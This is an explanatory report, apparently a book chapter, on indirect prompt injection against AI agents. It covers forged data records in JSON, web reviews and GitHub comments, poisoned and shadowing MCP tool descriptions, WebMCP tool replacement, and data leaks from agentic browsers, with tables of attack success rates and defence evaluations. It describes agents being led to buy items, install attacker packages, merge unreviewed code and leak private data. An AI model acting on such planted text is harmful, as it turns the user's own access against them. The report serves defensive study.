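Choi and colleagues divide what a model receives into instructions (I) and agent data (D), and split agent data into trusted data (D_T) and untrusted data (D_U). Trusted data is what a tool or the agent's own software generates by its own rules, such as an email's sender field. Untrusted data is whatever outsiders can write, such as the email's body.

In both kinds of indirect prompt injection, the attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted data. If ‖ means "with this added", an instruction injection works when:

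LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side is the model's output for what it actually receives. The right side is the output it would give if the attacker's text were part of the instructions, and ≈ means that the two are almost the same. In agent data injection, the left side is identical, but the model responds as though the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

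LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Instruction injection therefore changes the agent's task, while agent data injection changes only the facts the agent uses to carry it out.

### How a model misreads a record

Tools often return records in JSON, a text format that separates records and fields with delimiters such as braces, colons and quotation marks. Suppose a stranger sends an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with Alice's address as the sender of the second. The email tool correctly returns one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two, one of them from Alice. If it does, and the user has asked the agent to do what Alice suggests, the agent will do what the stranger wrote.

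This resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites that build database commands from what visitors type. The website puts the visitor's text between quotation marks. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the database may treat it as the end of the text and run the rest as part of the command. The database uses a parser, a program that applies fixed rules, so the attacker needs exactly the right character. Because the rules are fixed, the website can prevent the attack by "escaping" the character, or marking it as ordinary text, and the parser will always treat it as text.

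A language model has only learned what records usually look like. In the JSON tests, GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 41.8% of attacks even though the attacker's quotation marks were escaped. The rate was 38.8% when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, which no JSON parser would accept as quotation marks.

Whether the planted text formed a valid record mattered much more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fake fields.

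### A product review that redirects a click

Browser agents often read a page through a tool that turns it into a compact list. The tool strips out the HTML tags and anything invisible, then numbers each remaining element. It also keeps a private map from those numbers to the real elements. To click an element, the model outputs its number, and the software uses the map to find and click the real one.

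In the first demonstration, the attacker posts a review on a shopping site. Part of the review imitates another entry in the list, a "Read More" button, but carries the number of the site's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click "Read More". The software's map correctly links that number to "Buy Now", so it buys the product. The attacker can predict the number because these tools number elements in order. That is presumably harder on pages that show each visitor different adverts or recommendations, which would shift the numbering.

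The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Antigravity also gave the model each element's coordinates, and the researchers could forge those too. An attacker only needs to post a review to put a false entry in the list the model reads, whereas the tests with swapped button labels required access to the page structure.

The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each element a random identifier instead of the next number in a sequence.

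### Comments and code on GitHub

The other two demonstrations targeted coding agents on GitHub, a service where programmers share and discuss code. Both worked against Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

In one attack, a developer runs into an error that people are discussing on a project's public page. Anyone can comment there, so the developer tells the agent to apply only the fix suggested by a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project. The agent fetches the comments with each commenter's name and role, and would normally refuse a command from a stranger. But the attacker's comment contains text made to look like a second comment, from a maintainer, recommending a package to fix the error. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

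In the other, the attacker submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and the developer asks the agent to review it and merge it if it looks good. The agent normally reads the description first and then fetches the code. The attacker's description contains a fake record of the fetch, including a tool call and a result that shows a harmless change. The model treats this record as real and merges the actual change without looking at it. In the researchers' example, the fake result showed a change that hid the password as the user typed it on a login page, while the real change added a script to the page.

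Choi and colleagues also made ChatGPT and Claude attribute emails to the wrong sender. In a Slack workspace, an ordinary member could make Claude Code attribute a message to the channel's administrator.

The attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data. For the web agents and the GitHub comments, the researchers could learn this by reading open code, watching the tool's output or reverse-engineering the software on their own computer. The companies' servers assemble the tool-call records and email formats, so the researchers used jailbreaks to make the models reveal them, which is less reliable. But The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from the smaller one, which is easier to jailbreak.

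### What the user saw before approving

Most of these agents ask permission before doing something risky. Claude in Chrome's permission message showed that Claude wanted to click on the website, but not which element or why, so a user waiting for a summary of the reviews could not tell this click from a legitimate one.

Claude Code's message was more informative and probably more misleading. It showed the installation command and described the package as one the maintainer had suggested. The model had written that description after misreading the comments, so it repeated the attacker's lie in its own words. For the pull request, the message showed only the merge command and the pull request number.

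Choi and colleagues did not test how often real users would approve these requests. Some would probably open the GitHub page and see who had written the comment, although a developer who checks everything outside the agent gains little from using it. The click message would be easier to improve, because the software already maps the number to "Buy Now" and could show the user that name without relying on the model.

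### Vendors' responses

The researchers reported the attacks to all four developers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. In July 2026, Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." No one had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

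That summer, Anthropic issued several patches for Claude Code, Google changed which environments Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, and OpenAI began documenting one of Codex's workflow files as untrusted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. These fixes addressed planted commands and ways around restrictions on running code, not forged records.

### How often models accepted forged data

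Choi and colleagues ran two sets of tests. The first gave models a single tool result and a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment, how many events were in a calendar or which identifier belonged to the "Submit" button. This set had 112 cases in JSON, mostly anonymised records from real Google and GitHub services, and 45 with synthetic web page data. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

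| Model | JSON records | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web results are less precise than they look. Every rate in that column is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model faced only 15 attacks. The models also date from the second half of 2025, and later versions may do better.

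The second set tested whole agents, all using GPT-5.2, on a modified version of AgentDojo. The researchers changed its tool results to JSON and added 108 attacks with forged records to its 935 existing instruction injections. Without added defences, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forged records 49.1%. Across all the defences tested, instruction injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, and forged records up to 50.0%.

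Part of that difference may come from the age of the attacks. AgentDojo's instruction injections have been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against similar attacks, while the forged records were new. The 0.2% therefore doesn't measure what a determined attacker with new commands would achieve, and the 49.1% may fall once developers train on forged records. The difference does show that resistance to instruction injections had not carried over to forged records.

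### Nine kinds of defence

Choi and colleagues assessed nine kinds of defence. The table gives their judgement of each and, for those they tested on agents, the success rate of agent data injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to separate instructions from data | 49.1% | Fails |
| Input filter | Looks for planted commands in incoming text | 50.0% | Fails |
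| Output check | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% | Fails |
| Planning first | Fixes the steps before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% | Fails |
| Two models | Lets only a model without tools read untrusted text | 25.0% | Fails |
| Limits on tool calls | Blocks actions that break a policy | 22.2% | Works with a fine-grained policy |
| Data-flow tracking | Labels data by origin and restricts its use | 23.1% or 0% | Works with a fine-grained policy |
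| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable text to field names or identifiers | 28.7% | Works for named fields only |
| Sanitisation | Strips delimiter-like characters from untrusted text | Not tested on agents | Works, but damages ordinary data |

The rate is the same for model training as for no added defence because GPT-5.2 already has that training. The input filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the 108 forged records. It caught only 34.9% of the instruction injections, so the near-zero rate for those is mainly due to the model, not the filter.

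The output check, also from Meta, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. Its stated reason was correct in only one of those 14 cases, so a person reviewing the other 13 would have been looking for the wrong problem. This kind of check tests whether an action fits the user's request, and the user had requested that the agent apply a maintainer's fix.

Asking a model whether a record is forged may not be enough either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested false notices of authority planted in agents' memory. Models asked to inspect their context could say that such a notice was forged, yet some configurations still tried to delete files. Across 50 prompts on 29 model services, the average rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule the researchers had fixed in advance and 20.2% if any attempt to delete counted.

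Planning first protects the list of steps but not the values used in those steps. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that follows the user's plan but goes to a bank account the attacker chose. Using two models has a similar weakness. The model that reads the email has no tools, but it can still extract the wrong sender and pass that name to the model that has tools.

Limits on tool calls helped when the policy covered the detail the attacker had changed. Progent, the system tested, cut the attack's success rate by more than half, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 81.4%. The attacks that still succeeded changed details that the policy did not restrict. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate sufficiently detailed policies automatically and accurately.

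Only CaMeL's strict data-flow tracking stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed just 36.5% of its ordinary tasks. The 23.1% in the table is for CaMeL's normal mode, in which a bug removed the labels from some untrusted data. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

### Random identifiers and stripped punctuation

Randomisation stops attackers from predicting what a genuine label looks like. For web pages, the software replaces each element's number with a random identifier, as Atlas does. For JSON, it adds six random characters to every field name and tells the model to trust only fields with those characters.

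In the single-question tests, attackers who did not guess the random text succeeded at most 3.0% of the time with JSON and never with web pages. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed for most models, though it fell by about seven points for Claude Opus 4.5 and five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JSON.

On web pages, an attacker who guessed the identifier correctly defeated the protection and succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 73.3%, compared with 33.3% when the identifiers were ordinary numbers. The identifier therefore has to stay secret while in use, but an attacker could not realistically guess it. The paper's example from Atlas has eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values if all are random. With JSON, even a correct guess hardly helped the attacker. The paper does not explain why, but the added warning may have made the models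 more careful in general.

Randomisation worked less well in whole agents, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. The successful attacks usually added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up an account's spending might include a fake transaction even though its field names lacked the right characters. Randomisation also can't protect text without named fields, such as the plain-text version of GitHub comments that some coding agents read.

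Even so, it is probably the best first step for browser agents, because it adds little overhead, needs no second model, and prevents the attack in which a review reuses a button's number.

Sanitisation is the traditional remedy for SQL injection, but it is a poor fit for language models. So many characters can pass for a delimiter that the software has to strip out nearly all of them. This reduced the attack's success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages, but it also broke web addresses and file paths in legitimate text. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON, and from 98–100% to 67–81% on web pages.

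Another approach uses markers that nobody can type. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise boundaries by special internal values, so an attacker who copies a marker's text does not reproduce its effect. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, imitating the markers raised attack success only from 0.00% to 0.48%. These markers separate instructions from data, so protecting a sender's name from the body of the same email would also require markers between fields.

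### False claims under the attacker's own name

Even perfect boundaries between fields would not make the contents of a field true. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make false claims without forging any labels in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99.

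The Amazon researchers count this as an injection because the buyer has no authority to decide the amount. If the user had asked only what the buyer was claiming, the same false statement would be ordinary misinformation. Wang, Xiang and colleagues make a similar distinction in *MetaPI* (2026). A job applicant's CV may claim, even falsely, that the applicant is a security expert, but it may not state that the personnel department has approved the hire.

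Across 90 such cases and five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. This rate can't be fairly compared with the 49.1% for forged records, because the models and tasks were different. There is also reason to expect forged labels to be more dangerous than these false claims. When agents resisted the claims, they nearly always cited the source the user had told them to rely on, and an attacker who forges a maintainer's name appears to be that source.

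The defences had some of the same weaknesses as in Choi's tests. A filter called DRIFT cut the success of direct demands, such as an order to issue the larger refund, from 15.0% to 2.4%. False statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 18.6%. CaMeL let through only 1.3% of attacks, but agents completed 13.3% of their ordinary tasks with it, compared with 95.3% without it.

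Progent, which had more than halved the success rate of forged records, barely helped here, and 15.4% of attacks succeeded. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, and its policy could not specify the right amount before the agent had read the order. Progent blocked only eight of 116 harmful calls by the two models whose actions the researchers traced. Repeating the user's request after every tool result lowered the success rate to 10.4% without making the agents less useful. That may work less well in practice, because every request in this test specified how to settle the disputed point.

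### Letting code read the labels

The software that runs the agent can often read a record correctly even when the model can't. An ordinary JSON parser would find only one email, from the stranger, however convincing a forged second one looked. A defence can therefore take the important labels directly from the tool's output, before the model can misread them.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) does this for the people and accounts that an agent's actions can affect. Its code collects identity fields, such as account numbers, from the results of trusted tools. An action may reach only recipients that the user named or that appeared in those fields. An account number in the body of an email does not count, even if the body is laid out like a record. The code also stores each name as a single value, so an address hidden inside a Slack channel's name does not match anything.

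This would not prevent all the attacks that Choi and colleagues demonstrated. "Buy Now" is a real button with a genuine identifier, and a forged email from Alice may name an Alice who is among the user's contacts. In those cases, the agent acts on a legitimate target for a false reason. *SPILLWAY*'s guarantee also depends on honest tools, so it does not cover a tool provider that itself puts the attacker's values into the identity fields.

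## Instructions hidden in the descriptions of third-party tools

An agent reads a tool's description before it calls the tool, so a dishonest provider can attack through the description without waiting to return a forged result. The sixth assumption is that this description is honest. If it isn't, the provider may be able to change how the agent uses other providers' tools.

### A stranger's text before the first call

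In MCP, a server offers one or more tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the specification, the client requests a list of a server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The client then puts this material into the model's context.

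The server's owner has therefore written part of the agent's context before any tool runs. The same context contains the descriptions from every connected server, and nothing restricts a description to its own tool.

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defines it as placing malicious instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user usually does not, because many clients show only a simplified version. The company wrote a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The description told the agent to read the user's private SSH key and a file of stored credentials, and to pass them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor did so after asking the user for permission, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

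In cross-tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with an addition tool whose description contained a false rule about sending email. Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The addition tool never had to run, so a user checking the tool calls would have seen only the trusted email tool. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, connects such attacks to the confused deputy problem. Here, the attacker chooses the recipient of messages that the email tool sends with the user's authority.

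A server can also present a harmless tool description when the user approves it, then replace it with a malicious one, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The protocol has to allow changes because honest developers add and revise tools, so approval at installation is weak evidence of what the agent will read later.

### Poisoned tools alongside real ones

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning on a large scale in *MCPTox*. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned tools to go with them. In each case, the agent received the server's real tool descriptions, one poisoned description and an ordinary user request. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497, and a later study cites 1,312.

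An attack succeeded only if the agent called a legitimate tool to do the harmful thing. The poisoned tool itself never needed to run. There were three types of attack, with these average success rates:

- A tool posed as something useful, such as a clock. When the user asked for the time, the description sent the agent to read a private file instead (36.7%).
- A tool posed as a background check and set a false rule for other work, such as reading a key before any file operation (26.7%).
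- A false rule changed one input to a legitimate tool, such as the recipient of an email (46.7%).

The last type probably worked best because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, with a single detail changed.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Agents almost never refused. The highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful content, and a request to open a file with a file-reading tool doesn't look harmful. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the planted rule. In another 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success, but it could still give data to the attacker.

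Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible to these attacks. Their evidence is strong for reasoning, which raised the attack success rate at all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8B version. The evidence is weaker for size, because with reasoning on, the 8B version was more vulnerable than the 14B, and the 32B was more vulnerable than the 235B. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

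The wording of a poisoned description strongly affects whether the attack works. Attacks from InjecAgent, an older test of commands in tool results, succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B when they were moved into tool descriptions. An agent reads a tool result while deciding what to do next, but it reads a description before it starts, so the planted text has to specify when the harmful step applies.

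### The same text in two places

MCPTox measures how often poisoned descriptions work, but not whether models follow them more or less often than instructions placed elsewhere. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested this on 10 open-weight models and 98 cases by putting the same malicious instruction, with the same false justification, in either the user's message or a tool. The tool version put the text in a poisoned description in 50 cases, in a tool result in 24, and in a description that shadowed another tool in 24.

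Their main measure is a version of what they call the Safety Asymmetry Score:

SAS_trust = ASR_tool − ASR_chat+T

ASR_tool is the attack success rate when the text arrives through the tool. ASR_chat+T is the rate when the text is in the user's message and the same tools are available. In both conditions, software checks whether the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's inputs. A negative score means the attack succeeds less often when the instruction comes from a tool. For Qwen3 Next 80B, the rates were 41.5% and 83.7%, so the score is 41.5 − 83.7 = −42.2 percentage points.

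The table gives the results for each model. Some scores differ by 0.1 from the result of the subtraction because of rounding. The researchers classed a model as built for tool use if its developer advertised tool use as a main aim of its training.

| Model | Built for tool use | Text in tool | Text in user's message, tools available | SAS_trust | Text in user's message, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
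| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 47.3% | 36.7% | +10.5 | 12.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | Yes | 37.1% | 35.4% | +1.7 | 16.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Yes | 43.9% | 45.6% | −1.7 | 21.8% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | Yes | 34.7% | 61.2% | −26.5 | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Yes | 41.5% | 83.7% | −42.2 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | No | 59.2% | 85.7% | −26.5 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 45.6% | 75.9% | −30.3 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 39.3% | 74.6% | −35.3 | 55.9% |
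| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 40.1% | 79.3% | −39.1 | 55.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 25.2% | 73.1% | −48.0 | 62.2% |

Models built for tool use and other models both did what the tool text said about 41% of the time. When the instruction was in the user's message, the models built for tool use complied 52.5% of the time and the others 77.7%. That difference accounts for the gap between their average scores, −11.6 and −35.8 respectively. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models built for tool use discount instructions from tools much less, which is correct only relative to how they treat instructions from the user. A high rate of compliance with the user is not necessarily a fault, because models should usually obey the user.

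The two groups also overlap. Qwen3 Next, which was built for tool use, discounted tool text more than four of the five general models did. With only five models in each group, adding a few more could easily change the size of the gap.

In a further test, the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, and the two groups complied 49.7% and 56.5% of the time, so a description has less weight than the developer's own instructions. In another, they presented the poisoned description as a catalogue entry for a tool that the model could not call, and the success rate fell by roughly half, to about 26% in both groups. Disabling a suspicious tool while leaving its description in the context would therefore give only partial protection.

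The source of the text also affected the models' internal representations. Syed and Yasaei trained simple classifiers on the activations of GPT-OSS 120B to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers were at least 94% accurate when trained and tested on the same channel, but those trained on user messages and tested on tool descriptions, or the reverse, generally did no better than chance. A monitor trained on malicious user messages could therefore miss the same instruction in a tool description.

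### Whether access to tools raises compliance

The last column of the table gives the results when the instruction was in the user's message and the model had no tools. Adding tools raised the attack success rate for all ten models, most for Qwen3 Next (from 16.0% to 83.7%) and least for GLM 4.5 Air (from 55.3% to 61.2%).

Some of that increase comes from the scoring. Software checked for a specific tool call when the model had tools, but when it had none, a language model judged the written reply unless it was an obvious refusal. When the researchers compared this judge with human raters, its only errors were missing cases that the raters counted as compliance, so the figures without tools are probably too low. The two conditions also measure different behaviour, since a model with no tools can only say that it will read a file, or explain that it can't.

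The models never made the harmful call when they had the same tools but saw no malicious text, so they were not simply calling tools at random. The safest conclusion is that a model that can act on a bad instruction often does, and that its replies in a chat window are a poor guide to what it would do with tools. If a developer tests a model without tools and then connects it to an email account, the tests don't cover the product that users will get.

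The researchers did not vary the number of tools in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a long list is more dangerous than a short one. They also ran their ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, which draws on many more tools than their own catalogue of 16. Attack success rates were 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16% to 73% on their own tool-poisoning cases. The difference can't be attributed to the number of tools, because the tools in MCPTox also had more realistic names and the attacker's goals were less conspicuous.

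An agent's combination of tools probably matters more than the number of tools. In a March 2026 post about tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. The danger comes from combining access to private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". People can easily assemble this combination by accident with MCP, because they routinely connect servers from several suppliers in one session.

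### Descriptions compared with results

Syed and Yasaei also compared attacks in tool descriptions with attacks in tool results. Among models built for tool use, attacks in descriptions succeeded 53.3% of the time and attacks in results 6.7%. For the other models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. They attribute the difference to models treating descriptions as instructions and results as data. That would fit with years of training models to resist commands in tool results.

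This comparison is less controlled than the one with the user's message. The figures for tool descriptions come from the 50 poisoning cases, and those for tool results come from the 24 cases written for results, so the attacks differed in more than their position.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a tool controlled by the attacker and put exactly the same text either in the tool's description or in what it returned. Across 13 models and AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, attacks succeeded slightly more often on average when the text was in the tool's results (37.5%) than when it was in the description (31.5%).

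Individual models differ widely from that average, in both directions. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time in tool results and 74.6% in tool descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. The claim that models obey descriptions and treat results as data therefore describes some models well, but the opposite is true of others.

A model's safety ranking in one channel predicted very little about its ranking in the other. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the text moved between channels, and two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. A company that chose GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3 Flash based on a test in the wrong channel would have been badly misled.

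For most models, though, testing tool results alone missed little of the danger. Sakib and colleagues subtracted each model's rate for results from the higher of its two rates. The median difference was 1.4 points. The mean was 9.1, largely because of Gemini 3 Flash, at 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, at 29.4. The channel that was more vulnerable on three sets of tasks was also more vulnerable on the fourth 76.9% of the time, so a developer could identify a model's more vulnerable channel with a modest amount of testing.

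Defences that repeated the user's request, or marked outside text so that the model could recognise it, greatly reduced successful attacks through tool results, but many more attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded. A filter that also examined the descriptions reduced both kinds of attack.

### Tools offered by web pages

Someone has to choose to connect an ordinary MCP server, but WebMCP tools come from whatever page the agent visits, and the list of tools can change while the agent is working. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tested how a hostile script on an otherwise legitimate page could exploit this. The agents' four tasks were saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and so sent it data from the task.

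| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a genuine tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Claimed a genuine tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool falsely described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Hid the same kind of claim in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

In the first two methods, a fake tool replaces the genuine one and takes its name before the model chooses a tool, so the model is hardly being deceived. Similarly, a button can change after an agent looks at it but before the agent taps it. Better judgement would help only if the model could see who had supplied each tool. These attacks usually stopped the user's task at the first step, which might alert the user, but a fake tool that also did the real job could avoid that.

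False descriptions worked less often but were harder to notice, because the agent usually still finished the task. The models also differed more. In 40 runs, Claude never called the tool with the very long description, while Gemini seemed to treat the length as a sign of authority.

In a separate test, the replacement attack succeeded every time when the script acted before the agent started and never when it acted later. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the replacement happened after the session had begun, and the paper doesn't explain the difference very clearly. The success rate of false descriptions fell gradually, from 82% before the agent had handled any sensitive data to 28% just before its last step.

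Another test changed one part of the fake tool's definition at a time. One part was a label, meant to help software judge risk, that falsely said the tool only read data. This label alone, without a misleading description, made the attack work 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 and every time on the other two models.

The paper recommends that browsers tie each tool to the site or script that supplied it, limit what data third-party tools receive, and record when tools appear, change and run. Tying tools to their source would directly address the stolen names.

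### Poisoning over many rounds

Most of these tests end after a few tool calls, while real tasks may take dozens. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a poisoned description still works later in a task. The description told the agent to use the malicious tool whenever a certain kind of text appeared, and the researchers made that text appear at different points in a 20-round task.

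Simple poisoning had little lasting effect. Qwen2.5-7B ignored the planted rule from the start, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B followed it in some early rounds but almost never later. As the context grew, the models apparently stopped connecting what they saw with a rule they had read much earlier. Success rates from short tests may therefore overstate the danger of simple poisoning in long tasks.

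But the researchers developed a stronger form of poisoning that kept working across rounds and also worked on models they had not used to prepare it. Long tasks make the attack harder but still possible, so a developer should not rely on the model forgetting what it has read.

### What clients and scanners check

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places MCP's security weaknesses particularly on the client side. Much of the specification's advice is for clients, which should make clear which tools the model can use, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show a tool's inputs before sending them. Showing the inputs would have exposed the SSH key in Cursor's dialog and the wrong recipient in the shadowed email. However, a client can follow the protocol without adopting these recommendations.

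A firmer rule applies to the labels that indicate whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledged in March 2026 that most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it. Clients most often use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, so a client that believed a false "read-only" label might not ask. Where a user needs a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

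The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids a server from giving different tool lists to different connections. This should make it easier to inspect what a server offers, but the list may still depend on the caller's permissions, and a malicious server can break the rule.

Automated scanners can examine a server before anyone connects to it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Tencent that uses a language model to audit MCP servers, either by reading their source code or by testing them while they run. It can check for misleading descriptions as well as ordinary programming flaws. Because a poisoned description could also deceive the scanner's model, the scanner treats everything it examines as untrusted. Companies and tool registries could run such an audit before accepting a tool, but an official listing doesn't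 prove that a tool is safe, as the email assistant in the Chrome Web Store showed.

A scan can't detect changes made after it runs, so Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved description, and check the description against it each time they load the tool. If even one character has changed, the client can ask the user to approve it again. This would catch a rug pull in the description, but it would not catch one in the tool's behaviour, which the owner of a remote server can change while leaving the description the same.

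## Browser agents that carry the user's logins across websites

Even when none of its tools are malicious, an agent can do damage if it works inside the user's logged-in accounts. The seventh assumption is that the agent uses the user's access only on the user's behalf. This matters most in agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent. The same agent may have access to the user's bank account and email while it reads pages that strangers wrote.

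### A bank tab and a malicious tab

Suppose a user is logged in to a bank in one tab and opens a malicious site in another. The malicious page can run scripts, but the same-origin policy stops them from reading the bank's page. The browser gives each page w an origin with three parts:

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number)

Under the browser's same-origin policy, a script on one page can read data from another page only if both have the same origin, which includes the scheme (http or https) and the host name that identifies the site. The rule also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with adverts. It doesn't restrict the user, who can still copy a balance from a bank's page and paste it into another site's tab.

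An agent that can read both the bank's page and the malicious page can, like the user, copy text from one to the other. When it reads the bank's page, the text enters its context, and it can then type that text into the malicious page. No script has read anything it shouldn't, so the browser has nothing to block. The attacker only needs the agent to obey an instruction planted on the malicious page. Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner argue in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

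### Four zones and the routes between them

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and whatever the agent has read. Third-party servers, mainly those that run the model, receive that context. The browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's sites. The firm's attacks combine four kinds of movement between these zones:

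| Where data moves | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From the external network into the chat | Control over what the agent reads | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| From a website into the chat | Private data within the agent's reach | Personalised search results revealed the user's city |
| From the chat into a website | Changes to the user's accounts or sessions | A sign-in link logged the user in to the attacker's account |
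| From the chat to the external network | A way to get data out | The agent put private data into a web address and opened it |

Blocking every way an attacker can get private data out is difficult. Limiting the agent to approved sites did not stop the firm's researchers from extracting data. They had the agent look up invented addresses under an approved domain, with the private data included in the address, so anyone watching the unencrypted lookup could read it. They also had the agent search Google for the data together with rare words, whose use they could monitor.

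Keeping websites apart would not stop every leak either. In another attack, the researchers sent a user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed instructions in the message and collected contact names or pieces of other messages. It could send these back through Instagram's own chat, without moving data between websites.

### What seven browsers let their agents do

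Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built pages about an invented person named Alice, and each page or frame mentioned a different animal she liked. They then asked the agents which animals Alice liked. If an answer included horses, for example, the agent had read the embedded frame that mentioned them.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages for the user |
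|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
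| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers recorded "yes" if they saw the behaviour once, and tried at least three more times before recording "no". A "no" may therefore mean that the model refused, which a better prompt could change, rather than that the browser made the action impossible.

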